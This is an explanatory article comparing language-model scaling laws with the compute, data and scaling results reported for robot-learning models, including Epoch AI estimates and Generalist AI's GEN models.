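# Is robot learning scaling the way language models did from GPT-2 to GPT-4?

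## What scaling did for language models, and how robots learn

In robot learning, engineers train a model to control a robot, mostly from recorded examples, instead of writing the control program by hand. The field uses many of the same methods as language modelling, and many of its researchers hope to repeat that field's recent progress. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI went from GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, to GPT-4, which could pass professional exams. It did so largely by training the same general kind of model on more text with far more computing power, and researchers could forecast part of the improvement in advance. If robot learning has entered a similar period, spending on larger models and more robot data should improve robots at a rate engineers can calculate in advance. Judging whether it has requires knowing what improved in language models, how fast it improved,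 and what a robot model has to do that a language model does not.

### What a scaling law is

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, shows how to score these predictions using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of one in four scores 1.39, one in two scores 0.69, and certainty scores zero. The loss is the average of these scores over every token in a body of text. Researchers compute it on text they kept out of training, so memorising the training text does not help.

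A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the size of the model, the amount of data or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the set that shaped the field. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion, on datasets ranging from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. For a large model with a limited amount of data, they found:

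L(D) = (Dc / D)^a

Here L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, Dc is a constant of about 54 trillion tokens, and a is the exponent, 0.095. The constant has no fundamental meaning because its value depends on how the text is split into tokens. The exponent matters more because it determines how fast the loss falls as the data grows. Doubling D divides the loss by 2^0.095, or about 1.07, which is a 6% drop. Ten times the data lowers the loss by 20%, and halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data. If the exponent were 0.5, halving the loss would take only four times the data.

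The formula gives a loss of about 4.05 for the smallest amount of data in the study and 2.09 for the largest. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from under 2% to about 12%.

This kind of relation is called a power law. Multiplying one quantity by a given factor always reduces the other by the same proportion. On a chart with logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line, so a laboratory can train a few small models and extend the line to predict the loss of a larger one before building it. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for model size, with an exponent of 0.076, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. The fits held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in model size and more than two in data. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss. Laboratories could therefore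 reduce the loss by increasing model size, data and compute, without a new design.

Each law holds only while the other ingredients are plentiful. A developer who makes the model eight times larger needs about five times the data. Otherwise, the larger model starts to overfit, meaning it fits the quirks of its training text and improves less on new text.

### How the 2022 results changed the recipe

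Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to adjust the model afterwards. Total compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text.

Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make models larger. Their fits had the best model size growing as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this looks odd at first, because doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the model size does. The explanation is that larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss with less text. Developers followed the advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters,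 DeepMind trained Gopher with 280 billion, and Microsoft and NVIDIA trained a model with 530 billion, each on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split of a compute budget by following the lowest loss across many training curves, by varying model size at nine fixed budgets, and by fitting one formula to all the runs. The three methods implied that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. They concluded that model size and data should grow about equally, and that the large models of the day had been trained on far too little text. To test this, they used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of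 the size, on more than four times the data (70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter). Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost all the tasks they compared.

Their formula also corrects a feature of the 2020 law, under which the loss would sink towards zero for ever:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The A term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the B term is the penalty for finite data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted the constants to correct small errors in the original procedure, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists the new values. In the refitted formula, Gopher's size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.13, so most of its avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. Chinchilla's two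 penalties are both about 0.08. The two models' total losses differ by little more than 1%.

Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement between the two studies to the learning-rate schedule, which gradually shrinks the adjustments made during training. The 2020 study had not matched the schedule to the length of each run. Pearce and Song trace most of the gap to the 2020 study's omission of embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large part of a small model. When they simulated the 2020 set-up using the 2022 formula, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. A clear trend in small experiments had misdirected several years of spending on large ones, which is a reason for caution in robotics, where most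 published experiments are small.

Researchers are still revising the formula. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) show that the 2022 version predicts poorly when model size and data are badly out of balance, because it treats the two penalties as independent. They raise the sum of the penalties to one extra fitted exponent. On their own set of training runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on a second, larger set the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. Robot developers often face one such imbalance, a very large model with very little data.

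The 2022 result made scaling look harder for anyone short of data. A ten-thousandfold increase in compute calls for 100 times as much data under equal scaling, compared with about 12 times as much under the older advice.

### The four conditions

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates the compute behind the three best-known steps as follows.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the previous model |
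|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 160 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 70 times |

The GPT-3 figure can be checked by multiplying six by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³. The two steps together multiply compute by about 11,000 in four years. By the 2020 exponent for compute, that would lower the loss by about 37%. Although the reduction seems small, it was worth the money because four conditions held at the same time. Together they made this a compute-scaling regime, a period in which more compute brings predictable, general gains and developers can keep adding it.

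1. Error fell predictably over several orders of magnitude. The power laws above are the evidence, and the 2022 team used theirs to choose the size of Chinchilla before training it.

2. Lower error improved many tasks at once. Nobody trained Chinchilla for particular exams, yet on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it beat Gopher in 51 subjects, tied in two and lost in four. Its average rose from 60.0% to 67.6%.

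3. Developers could multiply data and compute year after year. The largest dataset in the 2020 study had 23 billion tokens, and Chinchilla trained on about 60 times as many. The text was already on the web, and collecting more of it cost little.

4. Developers did multiply them. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts the growth in compute for leading models at four to five times a year. OpenAI's own series from GPT-2 to GPT-4 grew about twice as fast as that.

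Every case from robotics has to meet the same four conditions, and it can meet some while failing others. A robot model's error might fall along a perfect line while the robot gets no better at folding laundry, which would meet the first condition but not the second. Or the gains might be real and general, but nobody can collect enough data to continue them.

The evidence for language models is stronger on some of the four conditions than on others. On the second, the comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher covers only two large models, and Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. They warn that Chinchilla's training text, four times as large as Gopher's, is more likely to include some test material. They therefore put more weight on MMLU and similar tests, where they thought leakage was less of a concern. On BIG-bench, another broad collection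 of tasks, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of 62. Chinchilla's gains on both benchmarks make it hard to dispute that the improvement was general.

The third condition depended on unusual luck. The roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, calls web crawling a "novelty pump" because, after developers removed duplicates, almost every new page contained something the model had not seen. They could therefore keep the training objective fixed and simply add pages. Much of the web was still useless, and cleaning cut Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. That still gave developers an enormous amount of usable text before they ran their first experiment.

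Language models have kept improving since GPT-4, though by 2026 more compute explains only part of the improvement. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, measured on its own code, and argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The record plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, without which outsiders cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes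 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss predicts a model's strength after pretraining well but leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models improve by trial and reward. The years from 2019 to 2023 are a cleaner comparison for robotics, because most of the gain in that period came from scaling up one simple objective.

### How a robot policy works

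Consider a two-armed robot at a table with a crumpled shirt on it. The robot has one camera overhead and one on each wrist, and each arm has six joints and a gripper. A trained model called the policy maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Vedder writes this as π(s) → a, where s is the state and a is the action.

For the shirt-folding robot, the state consists of the three current camera images, the current readings of the twelve joints and two grippers, and usually a typed instruction such as "fold the shirt". The action is a list of fourteen real numbers: a target angle for each joint and a target opening for each gripper. Engineers call such actions continuous because each number can take any value within its range, so an elbow's target can be 41 degrees, 41.3, or anything in between. A conventional motor controller, separate from the policy, then turns each target into electric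 current.

The robot needs new targets many times a second, at a frequency called the control rate. Suppose the rate is 50 times a second, which is common for arms of this kind (other robots range from a few commands a second to a few hundred). With fourteen numbers each time, the policy has to produce 700 action values a second, or 42,000 if folding the shirt takes a minute. Every value goes to a motor, but neighbouring values differ very little, so they are not 42,000 separate decisions.

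A large model may be too slow to process three images and compute an action 50 times a second. Many policies therefore predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before the policy predicts again. With one-second chunks, the shirt-folding policy outputs 50 sets of fourteen numbers, or 700 values, at once. The robot doesn't adjust to new images while it carries out a chunk. If a sleeve slips out of the gripper a tenth of a second into the chunk, the arms continue for the other nine tenths as if they were still holding it. Some developers shorten this delay by using only the first part of each chunk before predicting again.

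Most policies learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning from demonstrations. A person folds shirts by steering the robot's arms remotely (teleoperation), and a computer records the images, the joint readings and the commands at every step. One minute at 50 steps a second gives 3,000 examples of the form "in this state, the person did this". A hundred such demonstrations take under two hours of recorded time and give 300,000 examples. Training then adjusts the policy so that its actions come close to the recorded ones. In the simplest version it minimises the squared distance:

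error = average over all steps of |π(s) − a|²

If the person moved the robot's elbow to 41.3 degrees and the policy predicts 42.1, the error for that joint is 0.8 degrees. Some widely used policies encode actions differently and use other error formulas. The error on demonstrations kept out of training is called the action prediction error, and it is the closest thing robotics has to a language model's loss.

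To test whether a policy can fold shirts, someone puts a crumpled shirt on the table and lets the policy control the robot. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that end with a properly folded shirt. If 14 of 20 rollouts do, the success rate is 70%. A policy with a low action prediction error can still have a low success rate. This is partly because of compounding error, in which small mistakes grow as each one takes the robot further from the situations in its demonstrations.

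A policy trained only on those hundred demonstrations would have to learn from them what a sleeve looks like. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, instead starts from a model already trained on images and text from the web. The developer keeps that model's parameters, adds a way of producing actions, and continues the training on robot data. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) and π0 (2024), by the start-up Physical Intelligence, were both built this way. The web training helps the policy recognise a collar and understand the instruction, but the joint angles and gripper openings that fold a shirt have to come from robot data, because web pages don't record them.

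Developers usually split robot training into two stages, as they do for language models. Pretraining gives the policy a broad base from a large mixture of demonstrations, often covering many tasks and several types of robot. Post-training then uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set for a particular task or machine, such as good examples of shirt folding on one pair of arms. Vedder reports that many laboratories now build post-training on DAgger, a method in which the policy runs on the robot, a person supplies the right action where it goes wrong, and the corrections are added to the training data. He places robot learning roughly where language modelling was between the early web-scraping years and the curated datasets of 2023 and 2024, though the comparison is loose. He calls the field "science rich and data poor" because researchers already know from language models that scale matters,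 but have no internet-scale supply of robot data. He expects that imitation alone will not make robots reliable enough, just as it was not enough for chatbots, and thinks reinforcement learning in simulation will have to make up the difference, though this is one researcher's forecast.

Compared with predicting the next word, controlling the robot differs in several ways:

- The output is a list of real numbers, where a language model picks from a fixed vocabulary of tokens.
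- The answer has to arrive on time, many times a second or in chunks.
- Each action moves physical objects and changes what the cameras see next.
- Somebody has to record the training data, with a robot or with special equipment.
- Robots differ in their joints, grippers and cameras, so the same numbers mean different things on different machines.
- Measuring success takes physical attempts, one shirt at a time.

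## How much compute robot models have used

Scaling through compute requires developers to keep multiplying the compute they use for training. The best public evidence for robots is an Epoch AI dataset that runs to mid-2025 and covers 26 models for manipulation, in which a robot handles objects with its arms or hands. The largest of these models typically train with about 1% of the compute used for the largest AI models of any kind. That 1% overstates how much training happens on robot data, because it includes the compute used to train any language or vision model that the robot's developers reused.

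### The 26 models and their trend

To find candidates, Epoch AI searched two public reading lists on robot models and its own database, asked two robotics experts for suggestions, and added some notable works missing from these sources. It kept only works that tested a model on a real-world manipulation task. When a paper described several versions of a model, Epoch counted the one that seemed most generally capable.

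To measure growth, Epoch then narrowed the 26 models to the 14 that were among the five largest to date when they came out. The table shows four of these "leading" models and two well-known models that did not qualify.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 | Among the 14? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | Google Brain, UC Berkeley | June 2018 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1/22,000 | yes |
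| RT-2 | Google DeepMind | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ | 1.8 times | yes |
| OpenVLA | Stanford, UC Berkeley and others | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10²³ | about a third | no |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | October 2024 | 6.1 × 10²² | a fifth | no |
| GR00T-N1 | NVIDIA | March 2025 | 1.4 × 10²³ | just under half | yes |
| GR00T-N1.5 | NVIDIA | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.9 times | yes |

OpenVLA and π0 did not qualify because five larger robot models already existed in 2024. CLIPort, a 2021 model trained with only 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, qualified because so few models came before it.

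Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. The line rises from 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the start of 2018 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ at the start of August 2025, which is 7.58 years later. The yearly growth factor is therefore:

(2.3 × 10²⁴ / 2.7 × 10¹⁹)^(1/7.58) ≈ 4.5

The same calculation on Epoch's line for frontier models gives 4.9, so compute for robot models has grown about as fast as compute for frontier models but has not caught up. The frontier line was about 44 times higher than the robot line at the start of 2018 and about 100 times higher on 6 August 2025, the date Epoch used for its comparison.

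Fourteen data points over seven years give only a rough estimate of the growth rate. Epoch's 90% band for the robot trend line runs from 5.7 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2025, a factor of about 20, and is even wider in 2018. Lines joining opposite corners of the band give growth of between 2.7 and 7.7 times a year, so the data don't show whether the gap to the frontier is widening or narrowing.

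Compute for recent models also seems to rise less steeply than the line. GR00T-N1.5 used almost exactly as much compute as RT-2 did two years earlier. The largest total from 2023 onwards, 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below the line's endpoint. That total is for a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video model that researchers at Meta fine-tuned on robot data.

Part of the reason is an outlier from 2022, Google's PaLM-SayCan. It used the 540-billion-parameter language model PaLM to choose the next step of a task, while separate, much smaller policies moved the robot. Its developers did not train PaLM any further, but Epoch counts all of PaLM's compute, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and does the same for Inner Monologue, a closely related system from the month before. Refitting the line without these two systems leaves the growth rate at about 4.4 times a year, since both are near the middle of the period. But the line's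 value in August 2025 drops to about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the gap to the frontier grows from 100 times to more than 200 times.

### Inherited and robot-specific compute

Epoch AI's compute total for each robot model includes all the training ever done on any parameter that affects the robot's actions. PaLM-SayCan is an extreme case of this rule. For RT-2, the total includes the training of the vision-language model PaLI-X-55B and of the image and language models from which PaLI-X was built. OpenVLA's total is 190 times larger than that of Octo-Base, a policy released less than a month earlier by an overlapping group of universities. Most of that difference comes from OpenVLA's pretrained language model, since Octo's developers trained a small network largely from scratch.

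The rule makes sense for comparing what robots can do, because a policy that already recognises a collar or a sponge has an advantage. It is less useful for judging whether robot learning has its own scaling regime. That depends on robot-specific compute, meaning the compute used to train on physical data after, or instead of, language and vision training.

Epoch could separate this part for ten of the 26 models. The largest robot-specific effort was GR00T-N1.5, at about 10²³ FLOP, and NVIDIA needed synthetic and simulated data to get that far. The figures published for its predecessor are consistent with this. *GR00T N1* (2025) reports roughly 50,000 hours of pretraining on H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Developers rarely get more than half of that in practice. At 40%:

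50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²² FLOP

The estimate would be 4 × 10²² at 20% and 9 × 10²² at 50%. NVIDIA used up to 1,024 chips for a single model, which would complete the whole run in about two days.

The two ways of counting put robot learning at different points on the path from GPT-2 to GPT-4:

| Count, mid-2025 | FLOP | Against the GPT models | When the frontier trend passed this level |
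|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for leading robot models, inherited compute included | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 times GPT-3, a ninth of GPT-4 | September 2022 |
| Largest robot-specific training | about 10²³ | 50 times GPT-2, a third of GPT-3, 1/200 of GPT-4 | October 2020 |

Robot models were about three years behind the frontier by the inclusive count and nearly five by the robot-specific count. The robot-specific figure is about 0.05% of frontier compute rather than 1%. Any forecast that uses this trend to predict a date depends heavily on which count it uses.

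Robot-specific compute also seems to have grown more slowly. In October 2019, OpenAI used 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, with no language model involved. Growth from that figure to 10²³ FLOP in June 2025 averages about 2.3 times a year, half the published trend of 4.5 times a year. This estimate uses only two data points, and OpenAI's system learned by trial and error in simulation, where a developer can generate as much experience as the computers allow. Still, it suggests that much of the growth in the published trend came from robot developers adopting larger pretrained models.

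Both counts leave out some relevant compute. Epoch excludes the compute used to generate training data, for robot models as for others. NVIDIA's Cosmos models generated some of the data for GR00T-N1, and the largest Cosmos model took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 20 times GR00T-N1's own total.

Epoch also left out many models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their compute to within a factor of about 30. It searched papers and industry news in July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger training runs than those it lists. That is fairly good evidence that it didn't miss a larger robot-specific training run, but weaker evidence about compute inherited from base models. Gemini Robotics builds on a Gemini model, and Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.5 Pro used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Gemini Robotics inherited a similar amount, its total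 would be seven times the trend and close to GPT-4's, even before counting its training on robot data.

### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, included no new robot count between mid-September and early December 2026. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run of any kind, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Several robot developers have published enough about their 2026 models to allow rough estimates of robot-specific compute.

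LAP-3B, a policy with three billion parameters, is the easiest model to estimate. *LAP* (2026) reports about 50 hours of training on 64 of Google's TPU v6e chips, each with a peak of about 9.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Assuming the chips ran at 40% of peak, training took 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-2. Because the chips and hours are known, this estimate is off by at most a factor of two.

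*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a much larger effort, with more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data (demonstrations that people record with instrumented grippers, with no robot present) and models of 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters. The language-model rule of six operations per parameter per token gives an estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × seconds of data × samples per second × tokens per sample

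A sample is one moment from a recording, with its camera images and instruction, and 1,000 tokens is a reasonable guess for its size. The 100,000 hours contain 3.6 × 10⁸ seconds. If the 10.5-billion-parameter model trains once on one sample from each second, the total is 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. At ten samples a second, it is 2.3 × 10²³. The 5.1-billion-parameter model would need about half as much. The likely range is therefore 10²² to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which includes GR00T-N1.5's figure. Training on the data more than once would raise the total. Under Epoch's rule, the total would also include the compute used to train Qwen3-VL, the vision-language model Xiaomi built on.

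Another 2026 policy, LingBot-VLA, probably used less compute. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports about 20,000 hours of robot data and training software that processes 261 samples a second on eight GPUs. If each second of recording yields ten samples, one pass through the data would take the eight GPUs 32 days, or about 6,100 GPU-hours. If the GPUs perform like H100s running at 40% of peak speed, that is 9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

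World models, which predict video of what happens after an action, may use more compute than the policies do. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Robot Brains Boosted by 44,000 Hours of Human Video Learning* reports that one such model, DreamDojo, was trained in versions with two and 14 billion parameters on 256 H100s. At 40% of peak throughput, that many chips deliver about 6 × 10²² FLOP a week, so two weeks of training would exceed 10²³.

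The start-up Generalist may have used more compute for robot training than any of these developers. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a seven-billion-parameter model and 270,000 hours of data. The arithmetic used for Xiaomi gives between 4 × 10²² and 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Generalist says it used more compute and over half a million hours of data for the model's successor, GEN-1, but gives no FLOP figure. It trained GEN-1 from scratch, so Epoch's rule would add no inherited compute. GEN-1 could therefore rank below RT-2 in Epoch's dataset even if it had far more training on physical data.

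The disclosed 2026 policies give no clear sign that robot-specific compute has risen far above 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4.5 times a year would have brought it close to 10²⁴ FLOP by late 2026. A company that does not publish its compute could have done a run of that size.

### Is there a compute overhang?

Epoch AI infers that the gap comes from limits on how much compute laboratories can use effectively for robots, rather than from a lack of computers. Many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that also build much larger frontier models, and those laboratories could pay for a far larger robot training run if they expected it to help. Epoch suggests that the limits are scarce robot data and hardware constraints. Its evidence on data comes from private correspondence with robotics experts and from public commentary, including a 2024 conference talk that compared some of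 the largest public robot datasets with GPT-2's training text. If these limits ease, laboratories could use the spare compute they already own, which Epoch calls a compute overhang, and robots might improve quickly.

Alternatively, something else about robot learning may be limiting progress, so that more compute would not help yet, even with more data. Under either explanation, laboratories would limit large robot runs today, so the compute gap alone cannot show which is right. A better test is whether extra data makes extra training worthwhile.

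Xiaomi's experiments suggest that the amount of training data limits how much compute a robot model can use. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports training the 5.1-billion-parameter model on four amounts of data, from about 2,500 to 20,000 hours. With 2,500 and 5,000 hours, the error on held-out data fell at first and then rose, a sign of overfitting, and Xiaomi stopped those runs early. More compute would have made these models worse. With 10,000 and 20,000 hours, the error kept falling throughout training, so the same model could use more compute when it had more data.

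*EgoScale* (2026), a study of human video, supports the same conclusion. It reports pretraining models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video filmed from the wearer's point of view, training at each dataset size until the error stopped improving. The lowest error fell by about the same amount each time the hours doubled, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). The fit uses only five dataset sizes, but the models pretrained on more video also did better on real robots.

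These results favour Epoch's account, though its statement that compute "doesn't seem to be the blocker" goes too far. Xiaomi ran its data experiments on only a fifth of its recordings, citing its compute budget. Larger models also did better with the same 20,000 hours of pretraining data. Success rates in unfamiliar rooms were 61%, 75% and 79% for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added six percentage points, and doubling the model from 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters added four. On four tasks, differences that small could be partly luck, but they give no reason to think compute had stopped mattering. Compute may still limit companies with smaller clusters than Google's or NVIDIA's.

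The LAP project used over 4,000 hours on 64 chips for about 200 pretraining runs, 80 times the compute its final model needed. The total is around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as was used to train GPT-3. Its developers had enough compute for a much larger single run but chose to compare many small ones, as one would expect from researchers who do not yet know which recipe to scale.

The hardware constraint also limits how quickly developers could use up an overhang. A policy has to respond in time on a computer the robot can reach, and LAP's developers ran theirs on a single consumer graphics card. This keeps most policies to a few billion parameters. If models cannot grow much, nearly all additional training compute has to come from using more data. Under the assumptions used for Xiaomi, a 10.5-billion-parameter policy would need 9 million to 93 million hours of recordings to match GPT-4's training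 compute without repeating data.

The largest dataset that a developer has described so far is a million hours of first-person human video, at most about a ninth of what the GPT-4 comparison requires. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that Dyna Robotics pretrained a model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of such video. After further training on robot data, its average score on 14 tasks was 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, respectively. These are the company's own results, and they suggest that extra data still helps at a million hours. Because even this dataset is too small, laboratories could use their spare compute only as fast as new recordings arrive, unless they find a way to run much larger policies on robots.

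## Generalist AI's GEN models, the largest reported scaling result

If a shortage of recordings limits how much of their spare compute laboratories can use, the company with the most recordings is a good place to look for a scaling law. Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of physical data in November 2025 and more than half a million by April 2026, nearly all of it from people working with handheld grippers. The closest published equivalent is Xiaomi's 100,000 hours. Three roboticists from Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics founded Generalist AI in 2024, and Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, says it has bet almost everything on the idea that physical intelligence scales.

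Generalist AI released GEN-0 in November 2025, GEN-1 in April 2026 and GEN-1.5 in August 2026. Almost all the evidence about these models comes from the company's own announcements. The evidence is also harder to interpret with each release, because the company changed more things at once.

### GEN-0 and the small model that stopped improving

Generalist trained GEN-0 in several sizes and tracked each model's error in predicting actions on a long task excluded from training. The models with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six and seven billion kept improving as pretraining continued. The company calls the halt "ossification" and describes the contrast between the sizes as a phase transition. Researchers had previously seen ossification in language models with around ten million parameters, a hundredth as many as in the GEN-0 models that stopped improving.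 The company suggests that perception and dexterity may need more computation than abstract reasoning does.

The halt is believable, but the evidence for a threshold is weak. Under the 2022 formula for language models, every model of fixed size eventually levels off, because more data cannot reduce the error due to its limited size. A one-billion-parameter robot model could be following the same curve, with a large error due to size. To show a sudden transition, the company would need results from models between one and six billion parameters, and it names none. Xiaomi's smallest model, at 2.6 billion, falls in that gap. It did worse than the larger ones, but Xiaomi trained it on too little data to show whether a threshold exists.

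Where any threshold falls matters because policies have to be small enough to run on a robot. SemiAnalysis puts most frontier robot models between 5 and 14 billion parameters. If a model needs about seven billion parameters to absorb hundreds of thousands of hours of data, developers can double its size about once before reaching the top of that range. Li reports that Generalist has already scaled GEN-0 past ten billion.

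### The power law and its missing exponent

For its main scaling result, the company pretrained models on different subsets of its recordings, then post-trained each one on 16 sets of tasks at the same time, including building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. Models with more pretraining data had a lower error on all 16. Generalist fitted the results with the same power law that Kaplan and colleagues used for text. Its version predicts the error on a task after post-training and counts pretraining data in action trajectories instead of tokens. The company says it can use the formula to predict the error on clothes handling after pretraining on a billion trajectories, but it does not publish the exponent α or the constant.

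Without the exponent, nobody outside the company can tell how much more data a given improvement would take. Halving the error requires multiplying the data by 2^(1/α), where α is the exponent. That is about 10 times the data if α is 0.3, and about 1,000 times if it is 0.1. The table applies this to GEN-0's 270,000 hours, assuming that the number of trajectories grows in proportion to hours.

| Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Hours, starting from 270,000 | Fall in error from 270,000 to 500,000 hours |
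|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2.7 million | 17% |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 8.6 million | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 276 million | 6% |

Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it was adding 10,000 hours of data a week. At that rate, collecting the data in the first row would take less than five years, and collecting the data in the last row would take about 530. The company could truthfully describe the scaling in either row as a strong power law. Scaling language models was practical with an exponent near 0.1 because the text already existed.

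The formula also has no term for irreducible loss, which the 2022 language-model law includes. Robot demonstrations have irreducible loss too, because two people will pick up the same shirt in different ways and no policy can predict which way a given person will choose. A curve without that term can fit the measured range well and still predict too low a loss at a billion trajectories.

### Trials on real robots

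To check whether a lower error meant more completed tasks, Generalist ran blind A/B trials, in which the evaluators did not know which model was controlling the robot. When post-trained on 5.6 hours of task-specific data, models with more pretraining had higher average success rates. Models trained on the full pretraining set and all of the task data, more than 550 hours, did best, with success peaking at 99% on some tasks. Different people collected the pretraining and post-training data in different places, so the models could not have succeeded by memorising the test environments.

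These are the cleanest experiments in the series because they mainly varied the amount of pretraining data. They support a link between more pretraining data, lower error and better robot performance. They also show how much task data still mattered, since the best models had about 100 times as much of it as the models in the basic comparison. A customer who wanted 99% from GEN-0 might have had to supply hundreds of hours of demonstrations.

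### Does data quality matter more than quantity?

Generalist also concludes from its experiments that data quality and diversity matter "more than sheer volume". In support, it publishes one comparison of eight pretraining datasets collected by outside partners. In some, people did specific tasks; in some, they did whatever they liked; and others fell in between. The company pretrained a model on each dataset, then fine-tuned it on ten sets of long tasks, grouped under dexterity, applications and generalisation.

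Prediction error differed only slightly between the best and worst datasets, by 4.6% on dexterity and just under 4% on the other two groups. The company does not give the size of any of the eight datasets, so the comparison cannot show that quality outweighs volume. The amount of extra data needed to match a 4.6% improvement also depends on the missing exponent. It would be 16% at an exponent of 0.3 and 57% at 0.1.

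Combining datasets can increase a model's error, which should worry anyone who plans to pool recordings from many sources. Models trained separately on two datasets from the same partner each had a dexterity error of about 0.00306, but a model trained on both had an error of 0.00316, the worst of the eight. The combination did well on the company's second error measure, so a developer's choice of data can depend on which measure it trusts.

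### GEN-1: from 64% to 99%

For GEN-1, Generalist increased the pretraining data to over half a million hours, none of it recorded on robots. It then adapted the model to each task with about one hour of robot data. It reports success rates on three tasks for GEN-1, GEN-0, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
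| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The company's headline averages of 19%, 64% and 99% match the averages of these three tasks.

The increase from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pretraining, because it compares the same kind of model with and without pretraining. It does not show that a second quarter of a million hours would help as much as the first. The increase from 64% to 99% is more impressive commercially but much weaker evidence about scale. The company says it also changed the pretraining method, the post-training techniques and the way the model computes its actions while the robot is moving, and added reinforcement learning and a form of human guidance. It says GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model.

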